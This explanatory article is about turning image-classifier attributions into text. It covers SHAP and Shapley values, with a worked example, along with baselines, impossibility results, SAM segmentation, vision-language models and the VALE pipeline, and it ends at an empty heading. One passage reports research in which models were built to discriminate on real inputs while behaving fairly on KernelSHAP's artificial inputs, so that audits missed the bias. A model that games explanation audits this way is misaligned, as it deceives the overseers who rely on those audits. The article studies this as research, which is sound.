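# Explaining image classifiers in words with SHAP, segmentation and vision-language models

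## What are these explanations meant to tell people, and what are they built from?

An image classifier is a program that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. It gives each label a number, and the label with the highest number becomes the answer. The numbers add up to one, and people usually read them as probabilities. The usual version of ImageNet, a photo collection that many classifiers learn from, has 1,000 labels. For a clear photo of a bald eagle, a good ImageNet classifier returns a number close to 1 for "bald eagle" and numbers close to 0 for the other 999 labels, but it gives no reason for its choice. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and reading the weights does little to explain the choice either.

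One family of methods tries to explain an image classifier's label in words. These methods score each part of the image by how much it contributed to the label, use a second model to outline the object where the scores are highest, and use a third model to write a few sentences about that object.

### Why the label is not enough

A classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of statistical model on a standard set of 9,963 photos. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. The network's output depended mostly on the horse and rider, while the older model's depended mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a source tag. Removing the tag sharply lowered the older model's score for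 "horse" but hardly changed the network's. Pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". Nobody had noticed the tags before, since hardly anyone looks through that many photos one by one.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that accuracy tests can miss shortcuts because test photos often contain the same accidental patterns as the training photos. The shortcut may then fail when the classifier is used somewhere new. They describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals. Researchers call this reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to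 the sums.

The first thing people want from an explanation is to tell whether the label for a given picture came from the object, the background or an artefact like the tag.

### Where, but not what

The usual tool for this is the attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it raised or lowered the classifier's output for a class. Shown in colour, the map is called a heatmap, or saliency map, and people can lay it over the photo. Common ways to compute the scores include Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal signals, and LIME, which changes the picture and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP bases its scores on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out credit. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found attribution methods in 37 of its studies, or 72.5%.

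Maps work well when the highlighted region contains one obvious thing. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. It was trained on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. In a small study, the researchers showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any highlighted regions, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

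A highlighted patch of snow has more or less one reading, but a highlighted bird's head has many. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show a map for a photo that a classifier labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The high scores fall on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe, but the map doesn't show whether the stripe's colour mattered, or its shape, or both. The maps also almost always highlight the head or upper body, whichever bird is in the photo. The reader has to guess the rest and may well guess wrong. Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, similarly object that saliency maps address "where" and not "what".

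*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) found the same complaint among users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos, who were shown mock-up explanations. Their opinions were more divided on heatmaps than on any other type of explanation. Some found heatmaps intuitive, and one could see from the map why the app had confused two species of wren. But "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark, and one user asked of a highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated several types of explanation and gave saliency maps the lowest average score.

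The way the maps are drawn makes a good deal of difference to how hard they are to read. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, asked 120 people with no background in explanation research to pick the best of three neural networks of very different quality. The networks gave identical answers on five photos, so people had only the maps to judge by. They chose correctly about 38% of the time with LIME, hardly better than the one in three expected from guessing, and about 81% of the time with Grad-CAM. The test favored the maps, because the researchers had picked photos on which the better network also had the more sensible map. Even so, the Grad-CAM group rated their own understanding only just above the middle of a seven-point scale.

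The next stage of that experiment is probably the best early argument for adding words. Half the participants spent 15 minutes studying the explanation alone, and their choices barely improved. The other half spent the time in a text chat with what they thought was an automatic system. Their accuracy rose from 38% to 53% with LIME and from 82% to 92% with Grad-CAM. However, a human expert who understood the method was typing the answers, so the result doesn't show that a model that produces fluent text would help as much.

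### The parts of the pipeline

Turning a heatmap into a sentence takes two more kinds of model. The first is a segmentation model, which divides a picture into groups of pixels, typically one per object or part. The set of pixels for one object is its segmentation mask. Older segmentation models handled only the kinds of object they had learned, but SAM, the Segment Anything Model, can outline objects it wasn't specifically trained on, given just a single point in the picture. A point on an eagle's head could refer to the head or the whole eagle, so SAM can return several masks, each with a confidence score. A mask marks only a boundary and doesn't explain why a classifier chose its label.

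The other is a vision-language model, or VLM, which takes images and text as input and generates text. LLaVA, a widely used open VLM, joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors. The language model takes these vectors and the user's written request and generates a reply one piece at a time, where each piece depends on the picture, the request and the reply so far. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the reply fits the picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Conversational Explanations* that VLMs often produce convincing but untrue statements, known in the field as hallucination.

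*VALE* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) is the best-known complete pipeline combining these parts. It was motivated by what the paper calls a "semantic gap", meaning that heatmaps are useful to specialists but mean little to anyone else. SHAP scores the image, SAM outlines the object at the highest-scoring point, and a VLM describes the cut-out, given the classifier's label. For a photo of a bald eagle, the resulting text mentions the white head and tail, the brown body and the spread wings. This is much easier to read than a heatmap. But the VLM never receives the full set of SHAP scores, which affects what people can learn about the classifier from the description.

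### Sentences learned from people

Text explanations predate this pipeline. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built what they describe as the first deep-learning system to justify visual classifications in sentences. They distinguished introspective explanations, which describe how the model reached its output (for example, a certain internal filter responded strongly), from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output (for example, the bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes). They chose justification, arguing that it may be more useful to people unfamiliar with how such systems work.

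Their system learned from 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with five sentences for each photo. Hendricks and colleagues stress that the people who wrote those sentences were describing birds, not explaining a classification. To get something more like reasons, the researchers gave the sentence model the predicted species as well as the photo, and in training they rewarded it for sentences from which another model could predict the species. This made the text more specific, but some of the "evidence" in it came from the label rather than the photo. When they fed in the wrong species, "painted bunting", for photos of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole, the sentences named colours that were not in the photos. Two experienced bird-watchers also ranked the sentences from five versions of the system. The full version came first with an average rank of 2.78, and a version given the species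 name but no photo came close behind with 2.92.

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected justifications written by people. For pictures of people doing things, they asked annotators to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..", and gathered 54,090 explanations for 18,030 images. A companion set, for questions about pictures, holds 41,817 explanations. This took a lot of human work, and a new task with different labels would need more. The annotators were explaining the true action, not a classifier's decision, so their sentences describe how a person can tell, and a model trained on them learns to describe that too. Park and colleagues then scored the generated text largely by its similarity to the human sentences.

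*Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of that work, observed that a model, like a person, may use different evidence to make a decision than to justify it.

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) tried to close the gap in *NLX-GPT* by removing the separate explainer. One model writes both the answer and the reason in a single stream of text. This ties the two more closely together, but the model still learns its reasons from human-written explanations. It also replaces the classifier, so it doesn't help someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use. NLX-GPT can take an outside model's answer as input, but it gets no other information from that model.

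Three years later, two of the same researchers wrote more bluntly in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) that explanations from trained text models reflect what annotators want and not how the classifier reasons. This matters in practice because, according to Agarwal and colleagues, heavy use of human-written text may hide shortcuts. In the case of the horse classifier, people asked to explain why a photo shows a horse will mention the legs or the mane but not the tag in the corner. A model trained on their answers therefore has no example that mentions the tag, which is the explanation that would have been useful.

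Ready-made VLMs already write fluent descriptions of almost anything, so a developer can write a prompt instead of paying annotators for thousands of justifications. But the VLM has no more access to the classifier's workings than the annotators had. *CAuSE* (2025) notes that prompting a VLM can produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful.

### True, faithful or useful

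"Faithful" needs some care here, because people ask three different questions about these texts and often treat them as one.

All the explanations in the pipeline are post hoc, meaning that separate tools produce them after the classifier is finished. A hospital might, for example, add heatmaps to an X-ray classifier it already uses. A small decision tree needs no post hoc explanation because anyone can follow its branches to the answer. A post hoc explanation is separate from the classifier, so it may not match how the classifier works.

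Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the classifier's output. An explanation can be true of the picture without being faithful. Suppose a VLM is given one of the horse photos with a tag and writes, "This is a horse with a brown coat and a rider on its back." Every word may be true of the picture, and one can check this by looking or automatically. In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), for example, a program extracts phrases such as "feathers are speckled" and a second model searches the photo for each one. But the sentence is badly wrong as an account of the older classifier in the horse experiment, because the tag drove that classifier's output. Since looking at the picture can't establish faithfulness, someone has to intervene, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut out the tag and watched the score.

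A false description of a photo can also help explain what a classifier did. Sammani and Deligiannis discuss a classifier that labelled a photo of a leatherback turtle "volcano". Standard heatmaps were little help, since at best they showed that the turtle mattered. Their own method produced text about lava flows and a bright red glow. There is no lava in the photo, so the text is false as a description. But if the red light pushed the classifier towards "volcano", as they infer, the false text explains the label better than an accurate description of a turtle would.

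Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gives the example of a VLM that wrongly answers "Noon" when asked what time of day a photo shows, and cites a clock on a building, the lighting and the shadows as evidence. To someone who cannot see the photo, that sounds like careful observation. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tested VLMs' explanations of their own answers by editing the things in the pictures that the explanations cited. The answers and explanations often did not change as they should have, and the paper reports substantial gaps in faithfulness. If a VLM can misreport the basis of its own answer, there is even less reason to assume that it can correctly report the basis of another model's.

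Whether an explanation helps depends on what the reader is trying to do. "Because of the bird's head" might be true and faithful and still teach a bird-watcher nothing. A plausible explanation can also do harm by encouraging over-reliance, which means accepting the classifier's answer when it is wrong. One of the Merlin users said that a convincing explanation for a misidentified bird would be "detrimental" to people trying to learn, because they would be more likely to believe the mistake.

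## How does SHAP score the parts of an image?

In game theory, Shapley values are a way to divide money that several people earned together. Some of them may earn little alone but a lot together, so it wouldn't work to pay each person what they would have earned alone. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the same rule to divide up a model's output. For an image classifier, the parts of the image take the place of the people, and the number that the classifier gives to one class takes the place of the money.

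To find the payoff for a group of players, a program leaves that group visible, covers everything else with a baseline such as grey or blur, and runs the classifier on the result. The Shapley value of player i is then:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, and S is any group that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of players in S. v(S) is the classifier's output when only S is visible, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the output when i is visible too. The difference between them is i's marginal contribution to that group. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Σ means adding up the product for every possible S.

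The fraction weights each marginal contribution. If the parts of the image appear one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S are already there when i appears. The Shapley value is therefore i's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

In any one order, the steps lead from the fully covered image to the full image, so the contributions add up to the difference between those two outputs. The same must be true of their averages:

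φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(all parts) − v(no parts)

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It means that each SHAP score is a share of a specific total, in the same units as the classifier's output.

The argument for sharing out the total this way is that no other way satisfies a short list of conditions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual list. Two players who make the same difference to every group get the same score (symmetry). A player who never makes a difference gets zero (dummy). A player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of their scores in each game (additivity). Lundberg and Lee's list includes consistency, which means that a part's score can't fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before to every group. They point out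 that LIME, with its usual rule-of-thumb settings, can violate consistency, local accuracy or both.

### A worked example

Take an invented classifier that labels a photo "waterbird". The players are the bird, the water and the sky. These are its outputs for "waterbird" with different parts visible:

| Visible parts | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| bird | 0.35 |
| water | 0.45 |
| sky | 0.05 |
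| bird and water | 0.90 |
| bird and sky | 0.35 |
| water and sky | 0.50 |
| all three | 0.95 |

Three parts can appear in six orders. In the order bird, water, sky, the output goes from 0.05 to 0.35, then to 0.90, then to 0.95, so the contributions are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.05. The other orders work in the same way:

| Order of appearance | Bird | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird, water, sky | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
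| bird, sky, water | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| water, bird, sky | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| water, sky, bird | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| sky, bird, water | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| sky, water, bird | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.375** | **0.500** | **0.025** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. The bird's score is therefore 0.30/3 + 0.45/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.45/3 = 0.375. The three scores add up to 0.90, which is 0.95 minus 0.05.

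The label is right, but the water counts for more than the bird. The water and sky together account for 0.525 of the 0.90, so this classifier would probably do badly on a duck in a car park.

### Estimating the scores

Three players need 2³ = 8 runs of the classifier, and every extra player doubles the number. Twenty players need about a million runs, and fifty need more than 10¹⁵. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel were a player, the number of runs would be 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶, which has more than 15,000 digits. The *Exact explainer* in the SHAP software library goes through every combination instead of approximating, so it is only practical for a small number of players.

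One solution is to use fewer, larger parts of the image as players. Hiding a single pixel rarely changes a classifier's output much, so most methods score patches or superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Some use segmented objects. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, explained a classifier for breast ultrasound images with so few segments that they didn't need to approximate the scores. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, combined each segment only with segments that touch it or look similar, so the amount of computation grows much more slowly as segments are added. They kept these combinations because parts are often informative only together. For example, a guitar's strings don't help a classifier much without the guitar's body, since they could belong to a violin.

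The other option is to estimate the scores. Monte Carlo sampling does this by drawing some of the orders at random and averaging over them. It is simple but slow, since halving the error takes about four times as many orders. The sum property doesn't help detect a poor estimate. In the waterbird example, the first order alone gives 0.30, 0.55 and 0.05, which add up to exactly 0.90 even though all three are wrong.

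KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, estimates all the scores together. It picks combinations of visible parts, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear equation to the outputs:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME fits an equation of the same form, but KernelSHAP uses a particular weight for each combination:

weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

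Here k is the number of visible parts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of n. A combination gets a large weight if almost everything is hidden or almost everything is visible, because the effect of a single part is easiest to see there. The weight is infinite for the fully covered image and the full image, which forces the equation to match the classifier exactly on both and so preserves the sum property. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all the combinations, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. On the waterbird outputs, the fit returns 0.375, 0.500 and 0.025. In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the combinations, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needs fewer runs than Monte Carlo sampling for similar accuracy.

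The number of combinations needed depends on the number of players. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) used shapes in the image as the players and tried between 32 and 4,096 combinations on 200 images. They judged the scores by two standard tests. One removes the parts from highest-scored to lowest and measures how quickly the classifier's output falls. The other restores them in the same order to a covered image and measures how quickly the output rises. The results stopped improving at 256 combinations, but these tests depend only on the ranking of the parts, so the scores themselves may have needed more.

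KernelSHAP works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs, while gradient-based variants also need access to the network's internals. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and a network can compute it for all pixels in one backward pass. Integrated gradients, a close relative of SHAP, averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies the result by each pixel's difference from its baseline value. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP computes scores for small components of the network and passes them back from the output to the pixels. It assumes that the pixels are independent and the network is linear, but neither is true. Gradient-based methods aren't always faster than KernelSHAP. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured 1.64 seconds per ImageNet photo for integrated gradients, against 0.82 seconds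 for KernelSHAP with about 50 superpixels.

In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) describe the SHAP library's partition method for images. The program cuts the image in half along its longer side, then keeps halving the pieces to produce a tree of rectangles. The left half's score is the average of what it adds when the right half is hidden and what it adds when the right half is visible. For the upper part of the left half, the program averages over four cases, because the lower part and the right half can each be hidden or visible.

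The results are Owen values, which are Shapley values restricted to orders in which, once one part of a rectangle has appeared, the rest of that rectangle appears before anything else. Owen values usually differ somewhat from Shapley values, but the two agree for linear models. They also agree in the waterbird example if the water and sky form one branch of the tree.

According to the SHAP library's documentation, the partition method's running time on a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of players. For 50,176 pixels the square is still about 2.5 billion, so the user limits the number of runs. Within this limit, the program keeps splitting the region with the highest total score and leaves the rest of the image coarse. The documentation's example *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 runs. It shows maps made with limits of 100 and 5,000, and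 the regions are much finer at the higher limit. In one map, the high scores fall on the neck of a bird that the classifier labelled "American egret", with crane, heron and flamingo as its next choices.

The program spreads the score of each unsplit rectangle evenly over its pixels. Many pixels can therefore tie for the highest score, and a small region can look more important than a large one that contributed more. Suppose the bird in the example fills 5,000 pixels and the water 20,000. Each bird pixel would then get 0.000075 and each water pixel 0.000025. The heatmap would be brightest on the bird, and the peak point would fall there, even though the water contributed more in total. Checking whether the background drove the label therefore requires adding up the scores over whole regions, not just finding the brightest spot.

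The program also cuts the image into rectangles without regard to its content, so it may need many cuts to isolate an object that lies across the first few. Rashid and colleagues build the tree from the pixels upwards, merging neighbouring areas of similar colour first, and report that this locates objects with fewer runs. Prabhakaran and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method, got mixed results on ImageNet. The colour-based tree did better than the rectangles when they removed the highest-scored parts (0.175 against 0.280, where lower is better) but worse when they restored them (0.792 against 0.847, where higher is better).

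### What to put in place of a hidden part

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every pixel, even the hidden ones, so every output in the formula depends on the baseline that fills them in. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the payoff is the average output over everything that the hidden parts might contain, given what is visible. Programs can't compute this average exactly for photos, so they use simpler baselines. The image tool in the SHAP library offers a fixed value, a blur and two kinds of inpainting, which fill a hidden part from its surroundings.

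Kong and colleagues found that black, a common choice for covering regions, worked badly for their ultrasound classifier. It classed an all-black image as benign with 96% probability, apparently because benign tumours look like dark patches. Covering part of a scan in black therefore added evidence for "benign" when it should only have taken evidence away. The scores of all the regions add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the real scan and the all-black image, so if it gave a real scan a 97% probability of being benign, the scores would total just 0.01. Kong and colleagues replaced the black with random pixels that had the same mean and variance as the dataset.

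The waterbird example shows the same effect. Suppose the fully covered image had scored 0.50 instead of 0.05 and, for simplicity, the other seven outputs had stayed the same. All three scores would fall by 0.15, to 0.225 for the bird, 0.350 for the water and −0.125 for the sky, so the sky would look like evidence against "waterbird".

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared six baselines on ordinary photos and satellite images:

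| Baseline | Restoring parts (higher is better) | Removing parts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the image | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

The black baseline came last on both tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues blame this mainly on the satellite images, where black patches made the pictures very unlike those the classifier had learned from. No baseline was clearly best, since white came first on one test but fourth on the other. The test results also depend on the choice of baseline, because the same baseline covers the hidden parts during both scoring and testing.

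Each option has a weakness. Flat grey creates hard edges that rarely occur in photos. Blur keeps the colours and rough shapes, so blurring blue water may barely change the output of a classifier that relies on it. Inpainting looks more natural, but if it fills a hole in the water with more water, the score for that region will be close to zero however much the classifier relies on water. Inpainting is also much slower than blur, according to SHAP's documentation.

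All of these baselines can produce images unlike any in the training data, and training does little to prepare a classifier for them. Kumar and colleagues call this approach "inherently misleading". They describe an attack in which researchers built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

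Filling the gap with something realistic that fits the visible parts is closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, a part can then get credit without affecting the model, because it helps to predict another part that does. Suppose a classifier responds only to water. If the duck is visible, a realistic fill for the rest of the photo will probably include water, so showing the duck raises the output and the duck gets a positive score. The map would then hide the classifier's reliance on water, which is the kind of shortcut people hope to find. A crude baseline, though flawed, may well be better for finding such shortcuts, especially if one repeats the analysis with several baselines.

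### Are Shapley values the right thing to compute?

Some researchers would object to the scores even if the baseline were perfect and computing time were unlimited. Kumar and colleagues showed that the scores depend on how one divides the input into players. Suppose a segmentation model cuts the water in the example into left and right halves, and either half has the same effect on the classifier as all the water. The bird's score rises to 0.400, each half of the water gets 0.233 and the sky gets 0.033. The bird is now the top-scoring region, although neither the photo nor the classifier has changed. The two halves add up to 0.467, which is still more than the bird's score, so a reader who adds up the background would not be misled, but a program that picks out only the top region would pick the bird.

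They also question the additivity condition, quoting a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Their example is a model that multiplies several independent inputs, each averaging zero. Every input gets the same score, even if one is far larger than the rest. These equal scores reveal little about the individual inputs, but it's hard to say what division would be better, since removing any one input reduces the output to zero.

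Additivity also helps with another of their objections. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, such as why the classifier chose "egret" and not "heron". SHAP instead explains why the output for a photo differs from the output for a baseline, such as a grey rectangle, which few people want to know. But because the scores are additive, subtracting each region's score for "heron" from its score for "egret" gives a valid explanation of the gap between the two outputs.

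Another criticism of Shapley values is based on logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts an input as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. The paper shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant input and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of this for both classification and regression models.

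A simple model with two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, can produce such a case. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 2 when the second is 1 and −2 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first settles the output by itself, so the second is irrelevant. But with the average output over the possible input values as the baseline, the first input raises the expected output by 0.5 if it is added before the second and lowers it by 0.5 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, while the irrelevant input gets 0.5.

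Even if the arithmetic is right and the average effect of the first input really is zero, most people would misread a blank area on a heatmap as "this made no difference". *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes another measure of importance, but expects it to be efficient only in some settings, such as decision trees, so it doesn't help much with image classifiers.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a model is trained on collinear inputs, no ranking of those inputs that explains that model alone can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Collinear inputs carry much the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do. The paper says this is no criticism of SHAP, "which correctly computes Shapley values for each model", because the limit applies to every attribution method. The limit matters a lot to a scientist who wants to learn which features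 predict a disease, but less to a hospital that wants to understand the one classifier it has installed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) has the most far-reaching result. It covers every method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that has the sum property and scores each input separately when the inputs don't interact. The paper proves that, without further assumptions about the model, no test based on the score alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves close to a given input, for example whether slightly brightening a patch would raise or lower the output.

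This is because the scores compare the input with a baseline that may be far away. Suppose a model's output rises as the patch gets brighter. Changing how the model behaves further away can give the patch any score without affecting the model near the image. The same is true of a model whose output falls as the patch gets brighter, so both models can be given the same score. The proof only requires a family of models flexible enough to allow this, such as neural networks. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example of a misleading score. A model gives a person with value x the output 2 − (x − 1)², and the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets 2, which is the maximum, so any change in x would lower the output. But their score is +2, which may suggest that a higher x would be even better.

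Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did integrated gradients, plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME. I think these results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they seem.

The experiments tested small changes to individual pixels, but people mostly use heatmaps to find out which regions matter. SHAP addresses that question more directly because it scores each part of the image by the average effect of showing or hiding the whole part. However, the theorem also extends to groups of pixels, and positive and negative effects can cancel out in any average.

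*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds to Bilodeau and colleagues by showing that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, while scores for groups of inputs can succeed. This is a reason to score regions instead of pixels, provided the regions are the right ones. However, *Sum-of-Parts* learns its groups while training a new network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing classifier.

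Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. In their example, one tests whether a 5% change to the ten pixels of a watermark would move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. If a heatmap has already picked out a region, one can check it in only three runs by covering it with grey, blur and inpainting in turn and seeing whether the label changes.

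## How does a complete pipeline go from a SHAP map to a sentence?

VALE, which Natarajan and Nambiar published in August 2024 as a pilot study, runs a photo through a classifier, SHAP, SAM and a VLM in turn. For ordinary photos, all four tools are available ready-made, so nobody has to train anything. But each tool passes on only a small part of what it computed, which limits what the final text can reveal about the classifier.

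### From the photo to a point

For ordinary photos, the classifier is DenseNet121, a neural network already trained on ImageNet. Natarajan and Nambiar compared five such networks and chose this one because it was the smallest. The 92.3% accuracy they report is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five with the highest outputs. The network's top-1 accuracy is 75.0%, according to both a table in the VALE paper and Keras, a software library that includes the network. Top-1 accuracy matters more here because VALE explains only the label with the highest output. That label is wrong for about a quarter of ImageNet's validation photos, and VALE would explain the wrong labels just as it explains the correct ones.

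In the main example, DenseNet121 labels a photo "bald eagle" with a probability of 100%. SHAP then scores the pixels for that label, with a limit of 1,000 runs, and VALE keeps only the coordinates of the highest-scoring point. The photo is 224 by 224 pixels, so a single location replaces 50,176 scores. The later steps would be the same even if another region had scored almost as high, or if parts of the photo had counted strongly against "bald eagle".

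The peak point depends on the limit on the number of runs. With a limit of 100 or 200, it fell outside the bird, and SAM's mask took in background. With 300, 500 or 1,000, it fell on the bird. This fits the recommendation of 300 to 500 runs in SHAP's documentation. (Natarajan and Nambiar describe the limit as the number of ways to arrange the features, but according to SHAP's documentation it counts runs of the classifier.)

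However, they judged these maps by eye, expecting relevant features to have high scores and irrelevant ones low scores. If a classifier relies on the background, a correct map may well peak there, and it would look wrong by this standard. The eagle's map probably peaked in the background because its regions were too coarse, since the peak moved onto the bird as the regions became finer. If the peak had stayed in the background at 1,000 runs, the right conclusion might have been that the classifier was using the background.

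### From the point to a cut-out

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) introduced SAM and trained it on 1.1 billion masks from 11 million photos. An earlier version of the model had generated all the masks automatically.

SAM's image encoder turns a photo into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with 256 numbers for each cell. A prompt encoder turns a chosen point into another 256 numbers, which represent its position and whether it lies on the object or the background. A decoder then updates the point's numbers using the grid and the grid's numbers using the point, repeats this once, and calculates how likely each pixel is to belong to the object. The pixels above a cut-off form the mask. The image encoder does most of the computation but needs to run only once per photo. After that, each new point takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so trying several high-scoring points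 instead of one would add little time.

If SAM produced only one mask for an ambiguous point, it would learn to average the possible masks and outline each of them poorly. It therefore produces three masks, which often correspond to a whole object, a part and a smaller part. According to the paper's *Supplementary material* (2023), only the mask closest to the correct one counted towards the training error, so the other two could represent other interpretations of the point.

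VALE keeps the mask with the highest confidence score, which estimates the mask's intersection over union (IoU) with the correct mask. IoU is the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that are in at least one of them. If an eagle covers 10,000 pixels and a mask of the same size includes 9,650 of them, together they cover 10,350 pixels, so the IoU is 9,650 / 10,350, or about 0.932. In use there is no correct mask to compare with, so a small part of SAM learned to predict the IoU from examples.

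The eagle mask's score of 93.2% is an estimate of how closely SAM's outline fits some object. It isn't the probability that the object is an eagle or that the classifier used it. Natarajan and Nambiar relied on this score and didn't check the masks against hand-drawn ones.

The most confident mask isn't always the relevant one. Mintun and colleagues gave SAM one point per object on 23 datasets. Its most confident mask beat the strongest rival model on 16 of them, but the best of its three masks did so on all 23. On photos of people, the average IoU was about 0.55 with one point and 0.90 with three. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports IoUs from 0.11 to 0.91 for the most confident mask, with especially poor results for ambiguous prompts. A box around the object worked clearly better than a point.

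*UncertainSAM* (2025) points out that the right mask for an ambiguous point depends on what the user meant to mark. A person who clicks on a shirt knows whether they mean the shirt or its wearer, and can choose among the masks. Nobody chose the peak point with an object in mind, so VALE can only use the confidence score to select a mask. That score may favour whole objects. *An unsupervised approach towards promptable defect segmentation in laser-based additive manufacturing* (2023), which used SAM to find pores in 3D-printed samples, reports that the whole-object mask usually scored highest and the smallest part lowest. If ordinary photos are similar, VALE will tend to cut out the whole eagle even when the peak point is on its beak, and the cut-out won't show where the point was.

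### From the cut-out to a sentence

VALE gives the cut-out to LLaVA with a request to explain the object, followed by the classifier's label. For the eagle, LLaVA replied that the bird was in mid-flight, with its wings spread and its talons extended. But a person who described the photo wrote that the talons "appear to be stationed somewhere", presumably on a perch, so the bird was apparently not flying. Natarajan and Nambiar explain that the reply covers only the cut-out, and that birds usually spread their wings in flight. "Mid-flight" was therefore a reasonable reading of the cut-out.

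Removing the background also removes any shortcut in it. With the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, if the peak point fell on the horse even though the tag contributed more in total, the tag would be missing from both the cut-out and the text. If the peak fell on the tag, SAM would probably cut out the tag, and LLaVA would receive a picture of lettering with a request to explain the object "horse". A person would probably learn more from that cut-out than from the text.

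### What the label does to the text

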